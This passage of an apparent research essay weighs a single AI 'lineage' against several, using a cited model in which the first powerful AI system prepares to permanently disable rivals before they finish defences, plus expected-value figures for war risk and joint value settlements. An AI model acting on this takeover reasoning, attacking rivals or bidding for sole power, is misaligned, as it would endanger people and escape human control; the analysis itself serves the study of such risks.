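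Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the parties can also make contracts with an outsider, improvements of this kind exist in almost every game where the players' total gains can vary. The main exception is a game with a fixed total, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Two extremely spiteful lineages would be in that position, so they could not make their conflict less harmful by their own values.

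### The danger of reaching a single lineage

The first row of the table makes the single lineage look better than it should, because it leaves out how that lineage came to rule alone. The lineage may have won a race, staged a coup or destroyed its rivals, and its rise could have started a war, as *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when a single power would emerge. The first powerful AI system prepares to disable its rivals permanently, while the second tries to finish its defences in time. A single power emerges if

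$$\text{attack time} < \text{defence time} + \text{lag}$$

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. Suppose the lag is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3. The second system is ready around day 18, well before the attack. Allowing for some variation in these times, the chance of a single power is only about 0.3%. If the lag is about 60 days and an attack takes 6, a single power is almost certain.

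Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that timing will favour a single power. In cyberwar, an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find and repair nearly all of them. The attacker's advantage may shrink as both sides invest more, because the defender runs out of flaws to repair. More developers would also shorten the lag behind the leader, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that having more developers would make it harder for people to stop dangerous AI systems altogether.

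A single power in their model is therefore the result of a successful attack. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's computers might do little lasting damage, but a failed attempt could leave several powers that were now enemies. Suppose that trying to establish a single lineage adds a chance $w$ of catastrophic war, compared with settling for two. The single lineage is then worth

$$0.2(1-w)-kw$$

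If $k$ is 100, a $w$ of just 0.84% lowers this to −0.64, the value of having two lineages. When conflict could be this bad, the choice depends almost entirely on which path is less likely to lead to war.

The leader in the model usually attacks unless failure would carry a substantial penalty. If failure carried no penalty, it would attack with any chance of winning. People who want to make conflict less harmful therefore have to distinguish a failed bargain from a deliberate bid for total power. A rule that protected a failed attacker from retaliation could encourage it to attack.

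The winner of a race or coup may also be less likely than other lineages to have good values. If the winner's chance of having them were 10% instead of the usual 20%, two lineages with 20% each would remain the better choice until $k$ reached about 26. But a single ruler might provide part of the hedge alone. Forethought describes "superreflectors", who would have AI systems build the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. It guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would do this.

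A single lineage could also split later, for instance if distant branches changed in different ways or fought over resources. The branches might share the founder's moral mistakes, so people would face the danger of conflict between several powers without the hedge. With $k$ at 100 and a 1% chance of war, two branches with the same values would be worth −0.80, compared with −0.64 for two lineages with independent values.

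Even so, a single ruling power might have an advantage, because the danger of establishing it could be brief, whereas several powers could risk war for as long as they existed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour having several powers, but acknowledge that a one-time gamble on a single system could be safer if lasting conflict were likely enough.

### What each position assumes

Supporters of the hedge treat $k$ as close to zero, as Forethought's calculations do. If $k$ is 0 and $p$ is 20%, two lineages are better than one unless their chance of war is above 44%. Supporters can therefore accept a serious risk of war, but only if the lineages' values are largely independent and the good lineages gain a great deal from trade.

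Those who think the danger is too great may agree about $p$ and $r$ but assume a much higher $k$. If the risk of war, $r$, is 10%, a single lineage is better than two once $k$ is above about 1.2. That threshold rises to about 16 if $r$ is 1%, and 160 if $r$ is 0.1%. They may also expect extortion to leave good lineages with little, in which case the hedge could fail even with a low $k$.

If $r$ were 1 in 100,000, 13 lineages would be best even with $k$ at 100. Expecting capable AI systems to settle peacefully isn't enough to justify such a low value, because $r$ also has to include the risk from the early period when AI systems can fight but can't yet verify each other's promises. If each pair had a 1% chance of catastrophic war during that period, $r$ would be at least 1% even with perfect peace afterwards.

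A joint settlement can include more value systems without adding powers that could fight. Suppose five independent value systems share one AI system, and the future is good if at least one of them is good. The outcome then depends on the chance $f$ that the joint system fails, through a fault or because someone seizes control of it, rather than on $r$. If failure destroyed everything but did no further harm, the settlement would be worth $0.67(1-f)$. With $k$ at 1, this is better than the best arrangement of separate lineages if $f$ is below about 24%.

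If failure were as bad as war, $f$ would have to be below about 10% when $k$ is 1 and about 4% when $k$ is 10. When $k$ is 100, the best alternative is a single lineage, and the joint system would be better than one that never failed only if $f$ were below about 0.5%. Nobody has built a joint system of this kind yet, so there is no record of failures from which to estimate $f$.
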